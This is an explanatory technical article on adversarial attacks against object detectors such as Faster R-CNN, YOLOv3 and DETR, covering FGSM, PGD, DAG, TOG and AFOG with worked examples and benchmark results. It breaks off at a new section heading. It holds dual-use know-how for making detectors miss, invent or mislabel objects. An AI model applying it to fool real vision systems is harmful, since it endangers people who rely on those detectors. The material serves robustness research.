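# Adversarial perturbations against object detectors, and perturbed versions of real and synthetic image sets

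## How a detector makes predictions and how a small perturbation changes them

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class name such as "dog" or "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An adversarial perturbation, written δ, is an array of pixel changes computed to make the detector err. Adding it to an image x gives the attacked image x + δ. The two images may look identical to a person, but in the attacked image the detector may miss a dog, report one that is not there, label a dog as a cat, or draw the rectangle in the wrong place.

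Research on adversarial perturbations began with image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and extended to detectors around 2017. Researchers now also perturb whole datasets of photographs or of rendered and generated scenes to measure how much a detector's accuracy drops. How a perturbation causes errors depends on what the detector computes between the pixels and the final boxes, which differs between the main families of detectors.

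### From pixels to boxes

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector of the same name that works in two stages. Suppose the input is a photograph of a dog, 1000 by 600 pixels. A stack of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position, turns the photograph into a coarse grid of features, about 60 by 40 positions. At each position the network places nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, or roughly 20,000 in total. A small subnetwork, the region proposal network, then gives each anchor an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object, and four numbers that shift and resize the box. The two shifts are fractions of the anchor's width and height, and the two resizing numbers are natural logarithms of scale factors. For an anchor 128 pixels wide, a horizontal output of 0.25 moves the box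 by 32 pixels, and a width output of 0.2 widens it to 128 × e^0.2, or about 156 pixels.

Many of these boxes cover nearly the same area, so the detector has to remove the duplicates. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With an offset of 50 pixels, the IoU is 5,000 / 15,000, or 0.33. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats these steps on the remaining boxes.

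Ren and colleagues set that threshold to 0.7 for the proposals, which leaves about 2,000, and pass at most the 300 highest-scoring ones to the second stage. The second stage crops the features under each proposal, resamples them to a fixed size, and predicts a class (or "background") and a refined box. The detector then discards predictions below a confidence threshold and runs NMS again, this time within each class, to produce the final list of detections, which might have only one entry for the photograph of the dog.

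Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, built YOLO as one network that predicts boxes and class probabilities in a single pass, without a proposal stage. Redmon and Farhadi described the third version in *YOLOv3* (2018). YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN are by far the most common targets in attack research, according to Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*.

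For a 416 × 416 pixel input, YOLOv3 predicts boxes on three grids of 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 positions (*YOLOv1 to YOLOv10*, 2024). It predicts three boxes at each position, which makes 10,647 boxes whatever the image shows. Each box has four coordinates, one objectness score and one score per class, so an N × N grid with C classes yields N × N × (3 × (4 + 1 + C)) numbers (*Car Detection using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, 2018). With the 80 classes of COCO, a standard dataset of annotated photographs, each box has 85 numbers and the whole raw output has about 905,000. Score thresholds and NMS then reduce the boxes to a few detections.

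DETR ("detection transformer"), introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), uses neither anchors nor NMS. It feeds convolutional features into a transformer, an architecture in which every element of a sequence can draw on all the others. The transformer has a fixed number of output slots, 100 in the paper's model. Each slot outputs the centre, height and width of one box, along with a probability for every class and for "no object". COCO images contain seven annotated objects on average, so most slots should predict "no object".

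During training, an algorithm pairs each annotated object with exactly one slot. A second slot that predicts the same object adds to the loss, so the network learns to avoid duplicates. Carion and colleagues tested this by applying non-maximum suppression (NMS) to the predictions. NMS improved the predictions of the transformer's first decoding layer but slightly lowered accuracy at the last layers, because it deleted correct boxes.

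### Precision, recall and average precision

Researchers score a detector by comparing its final list of detections with boxes that people have drawn. A detection is a true positive if it has the right class and its IoU with an annotated box reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5, provided that no higher-confidence detection has already been matched to that box. Otherwise it is a false positive. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated objects that are detected.

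Take a small test set with four annotated dogs, on which a detector reports five.

| "Dog" detections, by confidence | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | correct | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | correct | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | wrong | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | correct | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each correct detection adds a quarter to recall, so here AP is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.69. The fourth dog adds nothing because the detector never found it. If a perturbation removes the detection at 0.90, the two remaining correct detections have precisions of 1.00 and 0.67, and AP drops to 0.42. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes, so if AP is 0.69 for dogs and 0.81 for cars, mAP is 0.75.

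These scores mean little without the IoU threshold. On the COCO validation photographs, the basic DETR of Carion and colleagues scores 62.4 out of 100 at a threshold of 0.5, 44.2 at 0.75, and 42.0 averaged over a range of thresholds. Papers also name these scores differently. Carion and colleagues use "AP" for a score that already averages over classes, while *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reserves "mAP" for an average over thresholds.

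### The training loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions lie from the annotations y. For most detectors it is a weighted sum of three terms. Leaving out the weights,

L(x, θ, y) = L_class + L_obj + L_box

where θ stands for the network's weights. Typical forms of the terms, which Winter and colleagues set out, are these:

- L_class = −Σ log p, summed over the candidate boxes that training has matched to an annotated object, with p the predicted probability of the correct class.
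- L_obj = −Σ [o log ô + (1 − o) log(1 − ô)], summed over all candidates, with ô the objectness score and o equal to 1 if the box should contain an object and 0 if not.
- L_box = Σ s(b − b̂), summed over the four coordinates of each matched box, with b the annotated value and b̂ the predicted one. The function s(z) is z²/2 for differences smaller than 1 and |z| − 0.5 for larger ones.

A candidate on the dog with an objectness score of 0.9 adds −log 0.9, or 0.11, to the loss. If the score falls to 0.1, the same candidate adds 2.30.

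Detector families divide these loss terms differently. Faster R-CNN has an objectness term and a box term in its proposal stage, then a class term and another box term in its second stage. In the proposal stage, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with an annotated box is above 0.7 or is the highest for that box, and as background if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. The remaining anchors don't contribute to the loss. DETR has no separate objectness term because it treats "no object" as another class. To get the same effect as lowering objectness in YOLOv3, an attacker has to raise the probability of "no object" in DETR.

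### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training holds the images fixed and changes θ to make the loss small. An attacker holds θ fixed and changes the image to make the loss large:

maximise L(x + δ, θ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The number ε is the perturbation budget. An attacker who wants a particular wrong prediction can instead maximise L(x + δ, θ, y) − L(x + δ, θ, y_target). This pushes the prediction away from the true annotation y and towards the chosen annotation y_target.

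The symbol ‖δ‖∞ denotes the L∞ norm, the largest absolute change to any value. Two other common norms are L0, the number of values that change, and L2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For δ = (3, −4, 0), the L0 norm is 2, the L2 norm is 5 and the L∞ norm is 4. On a colour image of 416 by 416 pixels, an L∞ budget of 8 allows all 519,168 values to change, each by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

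A whole-image perturbation of this kind makes small changes throughout the picture that are meant to go unnoticed. A patch changes only one region, usually with no limit on how much each pixel can change, so it is plainly visible but can work as a printed sticker.

Published perturbation budgets are not always comparable. Winter and colleagues found that ε strictly bounds the finished perturbation in one attack, EBAD, but limits each step in another, CAA. A third attack, OSFD, produced an L∞ norm of 7 when its ε was 5. The L∞ norm is also a poor guide to what people notice, so many researchers also report a perceptual measure of distortion.

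The simplest way to spend an L∞ budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed for classifiers in 2014:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, θ, y))

Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓL is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises. For small changes, the loss grows by roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the change in its pixel value. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, and it then equals ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Changes too small to see can therefore add up. If the 519,168 gradient entries have an average absolute value of one millionth, an ε of 8 raises the loss by about 4.2, as long as the linear approximation holds.

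Often it does not hold for long. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, give a reason: a network built from the common ReLU units is linear only within small cells of its input space, and the gradient changes from one cell to the next. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ, θ, y)), −ε, ε)

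Here α is the step size, and "clip" resets any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed one, which is the projection in the method's name. A further clip keeps x + δ between 0 and 255. (Despite the word "descent", the attacker climbs the loss.)

This example applies one step of the procedure to three pixel values. Let x = (120, 64, 253), ε = 4 and α = 2. Earlier steps produced δ = (3, −1, 2), so the current image is (123, 63, 255), where the gradient is (0.8, −0.02, 0.3).

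1. The signs are (+1, −1, +1), so the step is (+2, −2, +2) and δ becomes (5, −3, 4).
2. Clipping to the budget gives δ = (4, −3, 4).
3. The image would now be (124, 61, 257). Clipping to the pixel range makes it (124, 61, 255), which leaves δ = (4, −3, 2).

The second value moved as far as the first in step 1, although its gradient is forty times smaller. Only the sign counts.

### What attackers aim for and what they know

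An attack that raises the whole loss can produce any kind of error. Attackers who want one kind of error target one part of the output. A vanishing attack lowers the objectness or class scores of real objects until the detector no longer reports them, and a fabrication attack raises the scores of boxes that contain nothing. A mislabelling attack changes a box's class but leaves the box in place. A mislocation attack moves or resizes the box. Winter and colleagues treat the first three as main categories and put mislocation under "other", but it can lower AP as much as the others. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, a box whose IoU with an object falls from 0.67 to 0.33 becomes a false positive, and the object counts as missed.

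FGSM and PGD use gradients, which can only be computed with access to the model. A white-box attacker has the target's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker has neither, and can at most submit images and read the predictions. They can either query the target repeatedly or compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a detector they can inspect, and hope that it transfers to the target. Some authors add a grey-box setting, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

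### Why a detector is harder to attack than a classifier

A classifier produces one set of class scores, and an attack succeeds when a wrong class scores highest. To hide a dog from YOLOv3, the attacker has to lower the score of every candidate box that covers it. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes weaker duplicates only when a stronger box remains, so if the attacker suppresses only the strongest box, the detector keeps the next strongest. Each candidate box also has several outputs, and a pixel change that lowers one box's objectness score may raise another's.

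NMS also makes attacks harder because it doesn't pass back useful gradients. Suppose two boxes on the dog overlap heavily and score 0.90 and 0.80. Raising the weaker score to 0.89 leaves the final list unchanged, while raising it to 0.91 swaps one box for the other. Because the choice of boxes changes only in sudden jumps, its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide gradient ascent. Attackers therefore usually compute their loss on the raw outputs, before NMS, and check afterwards whether the filtered list has changed.

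Faster R-CNN has a similar gap between its two stages. A pixel change moves the proposals, which changes the features that the second stage crops. But the approximate joint training in Ren and colleagues' released code treats the proposal coordinates as fixed when calculating gradients, so an attacker who uses the same calculation gets a gradient that omits this effect.

None of this makes a detector safe, because having thousands of outputs also gives it more ways to fail, and an attacker who only wants to lower mAP can use any of them.

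### The early view, and what replaced it

In 2017 it was an open question whether anyone could fool a detector. Lu and colleagues, who presented their attack on Faster R-CNN as the first, thought that searching for boxes and resizing features would probably break up adversarial patterns. They lowered the detector's score for stop signs by taking hundreds or thousands of steps along the sign of the gradient, each about one unit on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. They concluded that all the perturbations they could construct had to be large, and that box prediction therefore "acts as a form of natural defense".

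The 2017 paper's own experiments support a narrower claim. On a single image, tiny changes were enough to hide a stop sign or a face from Faster R-CNN, but those changes were fragile. In a test on ten perturbed images, the detector found none of the stop signs, then found all ten after the researchers halved the resolution and restored it. The small perturbations also did not fool YOLO. Large changes were needed for one pattern to hide a sign across many video frames, at different distances and angles. The 2017 result is therefore evidence that small perturbations did not generalise well, but it provides little evidence that detectors resist them.

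The broad claim did not hold for later attacks. Nguyen and colleagues ran TOG, a family of gradient attacks on the detector's loss, on 5,000 COCO photographs, with an L∞ budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale and ten steps per image. The mAP of Faster R-CNN fell from 58.1 to 25.8, a loss of 56 per cent. Judging by the clean score, the IoU threshold was probably 0.5. Winter and colleagues report a larger drop for white-box TOG on YOLOv3, from 78.72 to 1.88 mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

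The narrower finding held up for longer, but newer attacks have weakened it too. When Winter and colleagues tested TOG's perturbations on a different implementation of the same YOLOv3, mAP fell only from 75.84 to 59.47. OSFD, a newer attack that distorts the features inside the detector, removed 91 per cent of Faster R-CNN's mAP using perturbations that were computed on YOLOv3 and changed no pixel value by more than 7.

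## Gradient attacks on class and objectness scores

To make a detector miss a dog or call it a cat, an attacker has to change the scores that determine whether the detector reports a box and with which label. The direct way is to compute the gradient of those scores with respect to the pixels and use it to alter the image, as PGD does. These attacks differ mainly in which candidate boxes they include, which wrong answer they push each box towards, and how they turn the gradient into a pixel change. The four attacks below are all white-box.

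### Dense Adversary Generation

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). DAG relies on Faster R-CNN's second stage classifying every proposal separately, so one image amounts to many classification problems that share the same pixels. Let f_c(x, t) be the score of class c for proposal t in image x, before the network converts scores into probabilities. The attack runs as follows.

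1. Give every proposal a wrong label. For each image, the attacker draws a random reshuffling of the classes in which no class keeps its place. If "dog" maps to "cat", every proposal on a dog in that image gets the label "cat".
2. Find the active set, which consists of the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly.
3. Add up the gradients over the active set: r = Σ [∇ₓf_wrong(x + δ, t) − ∇ₓf_correct(x + δ, t)].
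4. Rescale r so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, and add it to the perturbation: δ ← δ + 0.5 · r / ‖r‖∞.
5. Return to step 2. Stop when the active set is empty or after 150 rounds.

Step 3 gives the direction that most quickly lowers the loss Σ [f_correct − f_wrong], the total amount by which the correct classes outscore the assigned wrong ones. A proposal leaves the active set once any wrong class, assigned or not, has the highest score, and returns if the correct class regains the highest score. The classes include "background", so when the reshuffling assigns that label to dogs, the attack pushes the detector towards missing them instead of mislabeling them.

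Here is one round for a single proposal on a dog, with "cat" as the assigned label and only three pixel values to change. The gradients are invented, and they are much larger than real ones because on a real image the change in the scores comes from hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

| | Dog (correct) | Cat (assigned) | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the step | 4.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Gradient for the three pixel values | (0.6, −0.2, 0.4) | (−0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.2, −0.4) |
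| Score after the step | 3.55 | 2.88 | 1.10 |

Subtracting the dog gradient from the cat gradient gives r = (−0.8, 0.8, −0.2). The largest entry is 0.8, so the attacker multiplies r by 0.5 / 0.8 and changes the pixel values by (−0.5, 0.5, −0.125). This reduces the gap between the dog and cat scores from 1.5 to about 0.68. If the gradients stay the same, a second step brings the dog score to 3.10 and the cat score to 3.25, so the predicted class becomes "cat" and the proposal leaves the active set. The car score also changes, but only as a side effect. A PGD step would have moved all three pixel values by the same amount, whereas DAG moves the third value only a quarter as far as the others.

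The choice of proposals matters as much as the loss. The perturbation slightly shifts the boxes that the proposal network generates, and the detector may classify the new boxes correctly even if it mislabels every original one. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the IoU threshold for non-maximum suppression in the proposal stage from 0.70 to 0.90 while they computed the perturbation, which kept about 3,000 boxes per image instead of about 300. If two square boxes 100 pixels wide are offset horizontally, a threshold of 0.70 removes the lower-scoring one unless the offset is at least 18 pixels. At 0.90, an offset of 6 pixels is enough to keep both. Any box that the detector proposes later is then likely to lie within a few pixels of one already attacked.

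The researchers kept proposals from this dense set if their IoU with the nearest annotated object and their score for that object's class were both above 0.1. Perturbations became stronger as the set grew, but they took more rounds to compute.

In these older experiments, the researchers attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN on the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset with 20 object classes and a usual IoU threshold of 0.5. Each version used one of two feature networks, ZFNet or the 16-layer VGGNet, and either a smaller or a larger training set. With ZFNet, mAP fell from 58.70 to 3.61 for the smaller training set and from 61.07 to 1.95 for the larger one. With VGGNet, it fell from 69.14 to 5.92 and from 72.07 to 3.36, respectively. The detectors trained on more data had higher mAP on clean images but slightly lower mAP under attack.

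DAG has no fixed ε. Instead, its step size of 0.5 and limit of 150 rounds restrict the change to any pixel value to at most 75 units. Most images needed far fewer rounds, with an average of 47 for one ZFNet version and 41 for one VGGNet version. Fewer than one per cent failed to converge within the limit. In the paper's opening example, the largest change was below 10 units.

The attack depends on the pattern of the perturbation, not just its size. In a control experiment, Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, and the ZFNet detector scored 58.33, compared with 3.61 under the original perturbations. This was almost as high as its score on clean images.

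### TOG

DAG needs a proposal stage, so it can't directly attack a one-stage detector such as YOLOv3. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) removed that restriction with a family of attacks named after "targeted adversarial objectness gradients". A longer paper by the same team, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), restates the losses and tests more detectors.

The method reuses the detector's training code. That code contains a function that takes an image and a list of annotations and returns a loss. A TOG attacker gives this function a false list, or the true list with the aim of moving away from it, and applies one update in every case:

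δ ← clip(δ ± α · sign(∇ₓL*(x + δ, θ, y*)), −ε, ε)

Here y* is the list of annotations and L* is the part of the loss that the attack uses. A minus sign moves the detector's output towards y*, and a plus sign moves it away. The longer paper defines four attacks this way.

| Attack | Annotations fed in (y*) | Loss (L*) | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | The correct boxes and classes | Class, objectness and box terms | + |
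| Vanishing | An empty list | Objectness term | − |
| Fabrication | An empty list | Objectness term | + |
| Mislabelling | The correct boxes with a chosen wrong class | Class, objectness and box terms | − |

When the list of objects is empty, the loss function counts every candidate box as containing no object. Each box adds −log(1 − ô) to the loss, where ô is its objectness score. Vanishing attacks lower the sum of these terms, and fabrication attacks raise it.

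The gradient also determines which boxes' scores change first. YOLOv3 computes ô by passing a raw score through a sigmoid function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1, and the slope of −log(1 − ô) with respect to the raw score is ô. The slope is therefore nine times as large for a box with a score of 0.9 as for one with a score of 0.1. A vanishing attack begins with the boxes that have the highest scores. A fabrication attack has little effect on boxes with scores near zero and works mainly through those that already look slightly like objects. A mislabelling attack keeps the objectness and box terms in the loss so that the box stays in place while its class changes.

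The earlier report by Chow and colleagues defines two of these attacks differently. Its vanishing attack lowers the whole loss for an empty list of objects, but for YOLOv3 the two definitions are equivalent. The class and box terms count only candidates matched to an object, so an empty list removes them. Any constant weight on the remaining objectness term has no effect because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient.

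The fabrication attack itself changed between versions. The earlier version raises the whole loss, using the detector's own clean detections as annotations. This lowers objectness on real objects and raises it elsewhere, which is close to the attack the longer paper calls untargeted. The later version raises objectness everywhere. On SSD512, a one-stage detector with a 512-pixel input, the earlier fabrication attack reduced mAP from 79.83 to 8.34, and the later one reduced it to 0.50. Results reported as "TOG-fabrication" are comparable only if they use the same definition.

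Chow and colleagues set the perturbation limit ε to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Each attack had ten steps, and each step changed a pixel value by about 2. The mAP results below are from the longer paper, which kept the same limit and number of steps, and cover the 4,952 PASCAL VOC test images and 5,000 COCO images. Judging by the clean scores, the IoU threshold was probably 0.5 throughout. These results are also old, dating from 2020.

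| Detector and data | Clean | Untargeted | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, likeliest wrong class | Mislabelling, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, VOC | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| SSD300, VOC | 76.11 | 0.86 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.37 | 2.64 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 54.16 | 3.52 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 5.43 | 0.76 |

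Almost every score is close to zero, so mAP is little help in judging whether an attack produced the intended error. Chow and colleagues counted errors separately. When they chose the least likely class as the wrong label, nearly all objects received some wrong label, but fewer than 80 per cent received the chosen one. The untargeted attack is even less predictable. It filled the Faster R-CNN output with false objects on three of four example photographs, but left no detections on the fourth, a picture of two cats.

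The team also ran DAG on the same Faster R-CNN. The two attacks did similar damage, with an mAP of 3.56 after DAG and 2.64 after TOG. DAG was slower, needing more than 30 rounds and 8.0 seconds per image, while TOG needed 10 rounds and 1.7 seconds. But DAG's perturbations were much harder to see. Its images scored 0.999 on structural similarity (SSIM), where identical images score 1, and TOG's scored 0.862. DAG changed about half of the pixels and TOG changed almost all of them. This fits the way each attack uses the gradient, since TOG keeps only its sign.

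### AFOG and transformer detectors

A transformer detector such as DETR has no proposals, anchors or separate objectness score to attack. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, designed Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient (AFOG) for these detectors, though it also works on convolutional ones. AFOG splits the perturbation into two arrays:

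x_attacked = Π(x + A ⊙ P)

P is an ordinary perturbation, which starts as random noise between −ε and ε. A is the attention map, an array of multipliers that all start at 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and Π brings the result back within the budget. The attacker optimises the attention map separately for each image. Despite its name, the map is not part of the detector, and no network produces it.

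The loss compares the boxes and classes predicted for the attacked image with those predicted for the clean one, so the attack doesn't need human annotations. At each iteration, the attacker computes the gradient of this loss with respect to both arrays. P moves by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, as in PGD. A moves in proportion to its gradient, after a normalisation. (The paper's equations add the two updates and its pseudocode subtracts them. The aim in both cases is to push the predictions away from the clean ones.)

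If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the attacked image, then by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the map A is g ⊙ P. A multiplier therefore grows where P already moves the loss in the attacker's direction and shrinks where P moves it the other way.

For example, take two pixel values with ε = 8, A = (1, 1), P = (3, −4) and g = (0.5, 0.1), where the attacker wants to raise the loss. The gradient for A is (1.5, −0.4). One possible normalisation divides by the largest entry, which gives (1, −0.27), and a step size of 0.5 then changes A to (1.5, 0.87). With a step size of 2, P becomes (5, −2). The perturbation is now (7.5, −1.7), compared with (5, −2) without the map. The map has enlarged the first value, which helps the attacker, and shrunk the second, which still has the wrong sign. Because Π acts on the product of A and P, no multiplier can push a pixel past the budget.

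Earlier attacks fixed in advance which regions to favour, such as the objects or the background. In AFOG, the map typically starts on the main objects and then spreads, sometimes to areas not obviously related to them, such as the sky above a boat.

The vanishing version, AFOG-V, replaces the clean predictions with an empty list, as TOG does, but in DETR the empty list acts on class probabilities. With no objects to match, all 100 output slots have "no object" as their target, the box term disappears, and the loss is the sum of −log p(no object) over the slots. A slot that gives 0.90 to "dog", 0.04 to "cat" and 0.06 to "no object" adds 2.81, while one that gives 0.99 to "no object" adds 0.01. Lowering the sum therefore mostly changes the slots that detect objects. The probabilities in each slot add up to 1, so any increase in "no object" lowers the total for the real classes.

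To fabricate objects, AFOG-F keeps all the clean predictions, including those below the usual 0.5 confidence cut-off, and treats each as certain. A false object in DETR needs a class that scores higher than "no object", and the weak predictions supply one. YOLOv3 doesn't have this problem, because raising objectness is enough to create a false detection.

Yahn and colleagues attacked twelve detectors on 5,000 COCO images, using ten iterations and an ε of 0.031 (about 8/255). The mAP values below are probably averaged over COCO's range of IoU thresholds, because DETR's clean score of 42.1 nearly matches the 42.0 that Carion and colleagues reported using that average.

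| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| Deformable-DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

All twelve detectors lost most of their accuracy, including EVA, which has more than a billion parameters. Larger models mainly took longer to attack, from 1.5 seconds per image for DETR to 54 seconds for EVA on the same type of processor. The largest drop the paper reports is a factor of 37.8, from AFOG-F on AlignDETR. The general attack's largest drop is a factor of about 14, on ViTDet.

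The attention map's contribution to this is less clear. The paper reports an 83 per cent improvement over GHFD, the next strongest attack on Swin. But GHFD computed its perturbations on a surrogate detector, while AFOG had full access to Swin, so most of the gap may be due to that access rather than to AFOG's method.

The ablation is better evidence. AFOG did 15.1 per cent better on average with the map than without it, and the largest gain was 30.6 per cent, on InternImage. With the map, the attack reduced InternImage from 56.9 to 7.3 mAP. If the 30.6 per cent refers to the score under attack, the attack without the map would still have reduced it to about 10.5. AFOG has little or no advantage over TOG on convolutional detectors. On PASCAL VOC, YOLOv3 fell to 2.28 mAP under AFOG and 0.56 under TOG, and Faster R-CNN fell to 2.38 under AFOG and 2.64 under TOG.

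Yahn and colleagues also examined DETR's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image draws on the others. Before the attack, a point on an elephant was strongly linked to the rest of the animal, but by the eighth iteration that link was gone. They call this "catastrophic forgetting", a loose use of the term, since the detector's learned parameters never change. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) points out that AFOG disrupts attention only as a by-product of raising a detection loss. It proposes attacking the encoder's attention directly and reports that this works on both DETR's dense attention and the sparser, deformable attention of DINO, a later detector in the same family.

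### Trading success against visible change

DAG, TOG and AFOG all fix the step size or the budget in advance and accept whatever damage results. Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, let the attacker choose a level of visible change, or a level of success, and stop on reaching it. The update is

δ ← δ + λ · ∇ₓL(x + δ, θ, y) ⊙ M

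where λ is the step size and M is a mask made from the boxes that the detector currently reports. Pixels outside every box stay as they are. The update has no sign function, so pixels with large gradients change more. Although the paper presents object confidence as the target, L is the full loss, with class, objectness and box terms. The attacker runs the detector again at every iteration and redraws the mask around the boxes that remain.

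The distortion D is 1 − NCC, where NCC (normalised cross-correlation) is the correlation between the pixel values of the original and attacked images. D is 0 for identical images and grows as their patterns diverge. The attack stops when D reaches a chosen limit, enough objects have gone undetected, no boxes are left, or the iterations run out.

Adding 10 to every pixel value leaves D at 0, and because D pools the whole image, a strong change to a few pixels hardly raises it. A limit on D is therefore a very different constraint from an L∞ budget, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of TOG or AFOG.

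Pham and colleagues measured the trade-off between distortion and attack success on five sizes of YOLOv8, a 2023 model. With a distortion of 0.10, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, and further distortion added little. Larger models were harder to attack. For one photograph of a bear, the attack needed a distortion of only 0.0004 on the smallest model but 0.0564 on the largest, where the changes were more noticeable. The attack also needs more distortion if the detector reports boxes at lower confidence, because each box's confidence then has to fall further before the box disappears.

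On the COCO 2017 validation images, the attack reduced the smallest YOLOv8 from 25.04 to 0.06 mAP and the largest from 40.02 to 0.05. Faster R-CNN fell from 27.90 to 0.10, and a detector with a Swin transformer from 32.47 to 0.10. The researchers discarded detections with a confidence below 0.50, which probably explains the low clean scores. They probably averaged mAP over COCO's usual IoU range. These 2024 results are also historical, though they cover newer detectors than DAG or TOG did.

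The paper probably swaps the labels for one-stage and two-stage detectors in its DAG results. It shows DAG working on one-stage detectors and nearly failing on two-stage ones, where mAP falls only from 70.10 to 64.00. This is the reverse of how DAG works, and Yahn and colleagues report the same figure of 64.0 for DAG on SSD300, a one-stage detector. The claim that the newer attack is more consistent than DAG across detector types relies partly on this comparison.

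### Where these attacks break

A common cause of failure is a box that the attack didn't initially target. It may be a duplicate that NMS had deleted, or a box that scored too low to matter until the perturbation happened to raise its score.

DAG has this problem because it takes its list of proposals from the clean image. A proposal on the list can return to the active set, but a box that appears only in the perturbed image never enters it. Denser proposals reduce the risk but don't remove it. Xie and colleagues found that mAP under attack kept falling as they made the proposals denser, which suggests that boxes missing from the sparser sets had preserved some of the detector's accuracy.

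TOG's vanishing loss covers every candidate box at every step, rather than a fixed list of boxes. A box can still be detected after the attack if its score rises late. At a score of 0.10, a box contributes little to the gradient, and its contribution grows only as its score rises. If that happens at the ninth of ten steps, the attacker has only one step left to lower the score.

The same effect may explain why AFOG-V did more damage than the general AFOG attack on 11 of the 12 detectors. The general attack takes its targets from the clean detections, while AFOG-V's empty list covers every slot. One of the largest gaps was on DETA, a transformer detector that brings back NMS and so has spare boxes. DETA kept 25.6 mAP under the general attack but only 3.7 under AFOG-V. Yahn and colleagues did not test this explanation, and DETA differs from the other detectors in other ways.

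Pham and colleagues redraw the mask at each iteration so that the attack can follow new boxes, but this can be slow. In one of their photographs, the boxes didn't overlap, and the detector no longer found any objects after 90 iterations. In another, an orange lay inside the box around a person, and the attack needed about 580 iterations. Because the two boxes share pixels, a change that lowers one object's score can raise the other's. Pham and colleagues list overlapping boxes as a weakness of the method, though two photographs aren't enough to tell how often this problem occurs.

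The objects that most commonly withstood ten iterations of AFOG were the central subjects of photographs, often people. In the examples that Yahn and colleagues examined, AFOG's attention map focused on the wrong pixels. In one, it concentrated on a distant figure, and the attack filled that area with false detections. In another, it missed a fire hydrant, which the detector still detected. DETR's internal attention to these objects stayed intact.

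Success also depends on the stopping rule. DAG is supposed to run until nothing is classified correctly. In semantic segmentation, where the same algorithm relabels every pixel, that rarely happens on a dataset of street scenes, even after hundreds of iterations. According to *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022), DAG's released code therefore stops once 99 per cent of the pixels have a wrong label. Success depends on the detector's confidence threshold too. The photograph that Pham and colleagues perturbed produced no detections at a threshold of 0.50, but it still produced inaccurate boxes at 0.25.

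A perturbation usually loses much of its effect on detectors other than the one the attacker computed it for, and even resizing the image weakens it. Chow and colleagues computed TOG perturbations for YOLOv3 at 416 × 416 pixels, which reduced its mAP to 0.56%. When they resized the attacked images to 352 × 352, mAP rose to 25.26%. Resizing weakened DAG's fainter perturbations more. On Faster R-CNN, reducing the images from 600 to 300 pixels brought mAP back to 62.89%, compared with 65.33% for clean images of that size.

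## Attacks on box positions, region proposals and duplicate removal

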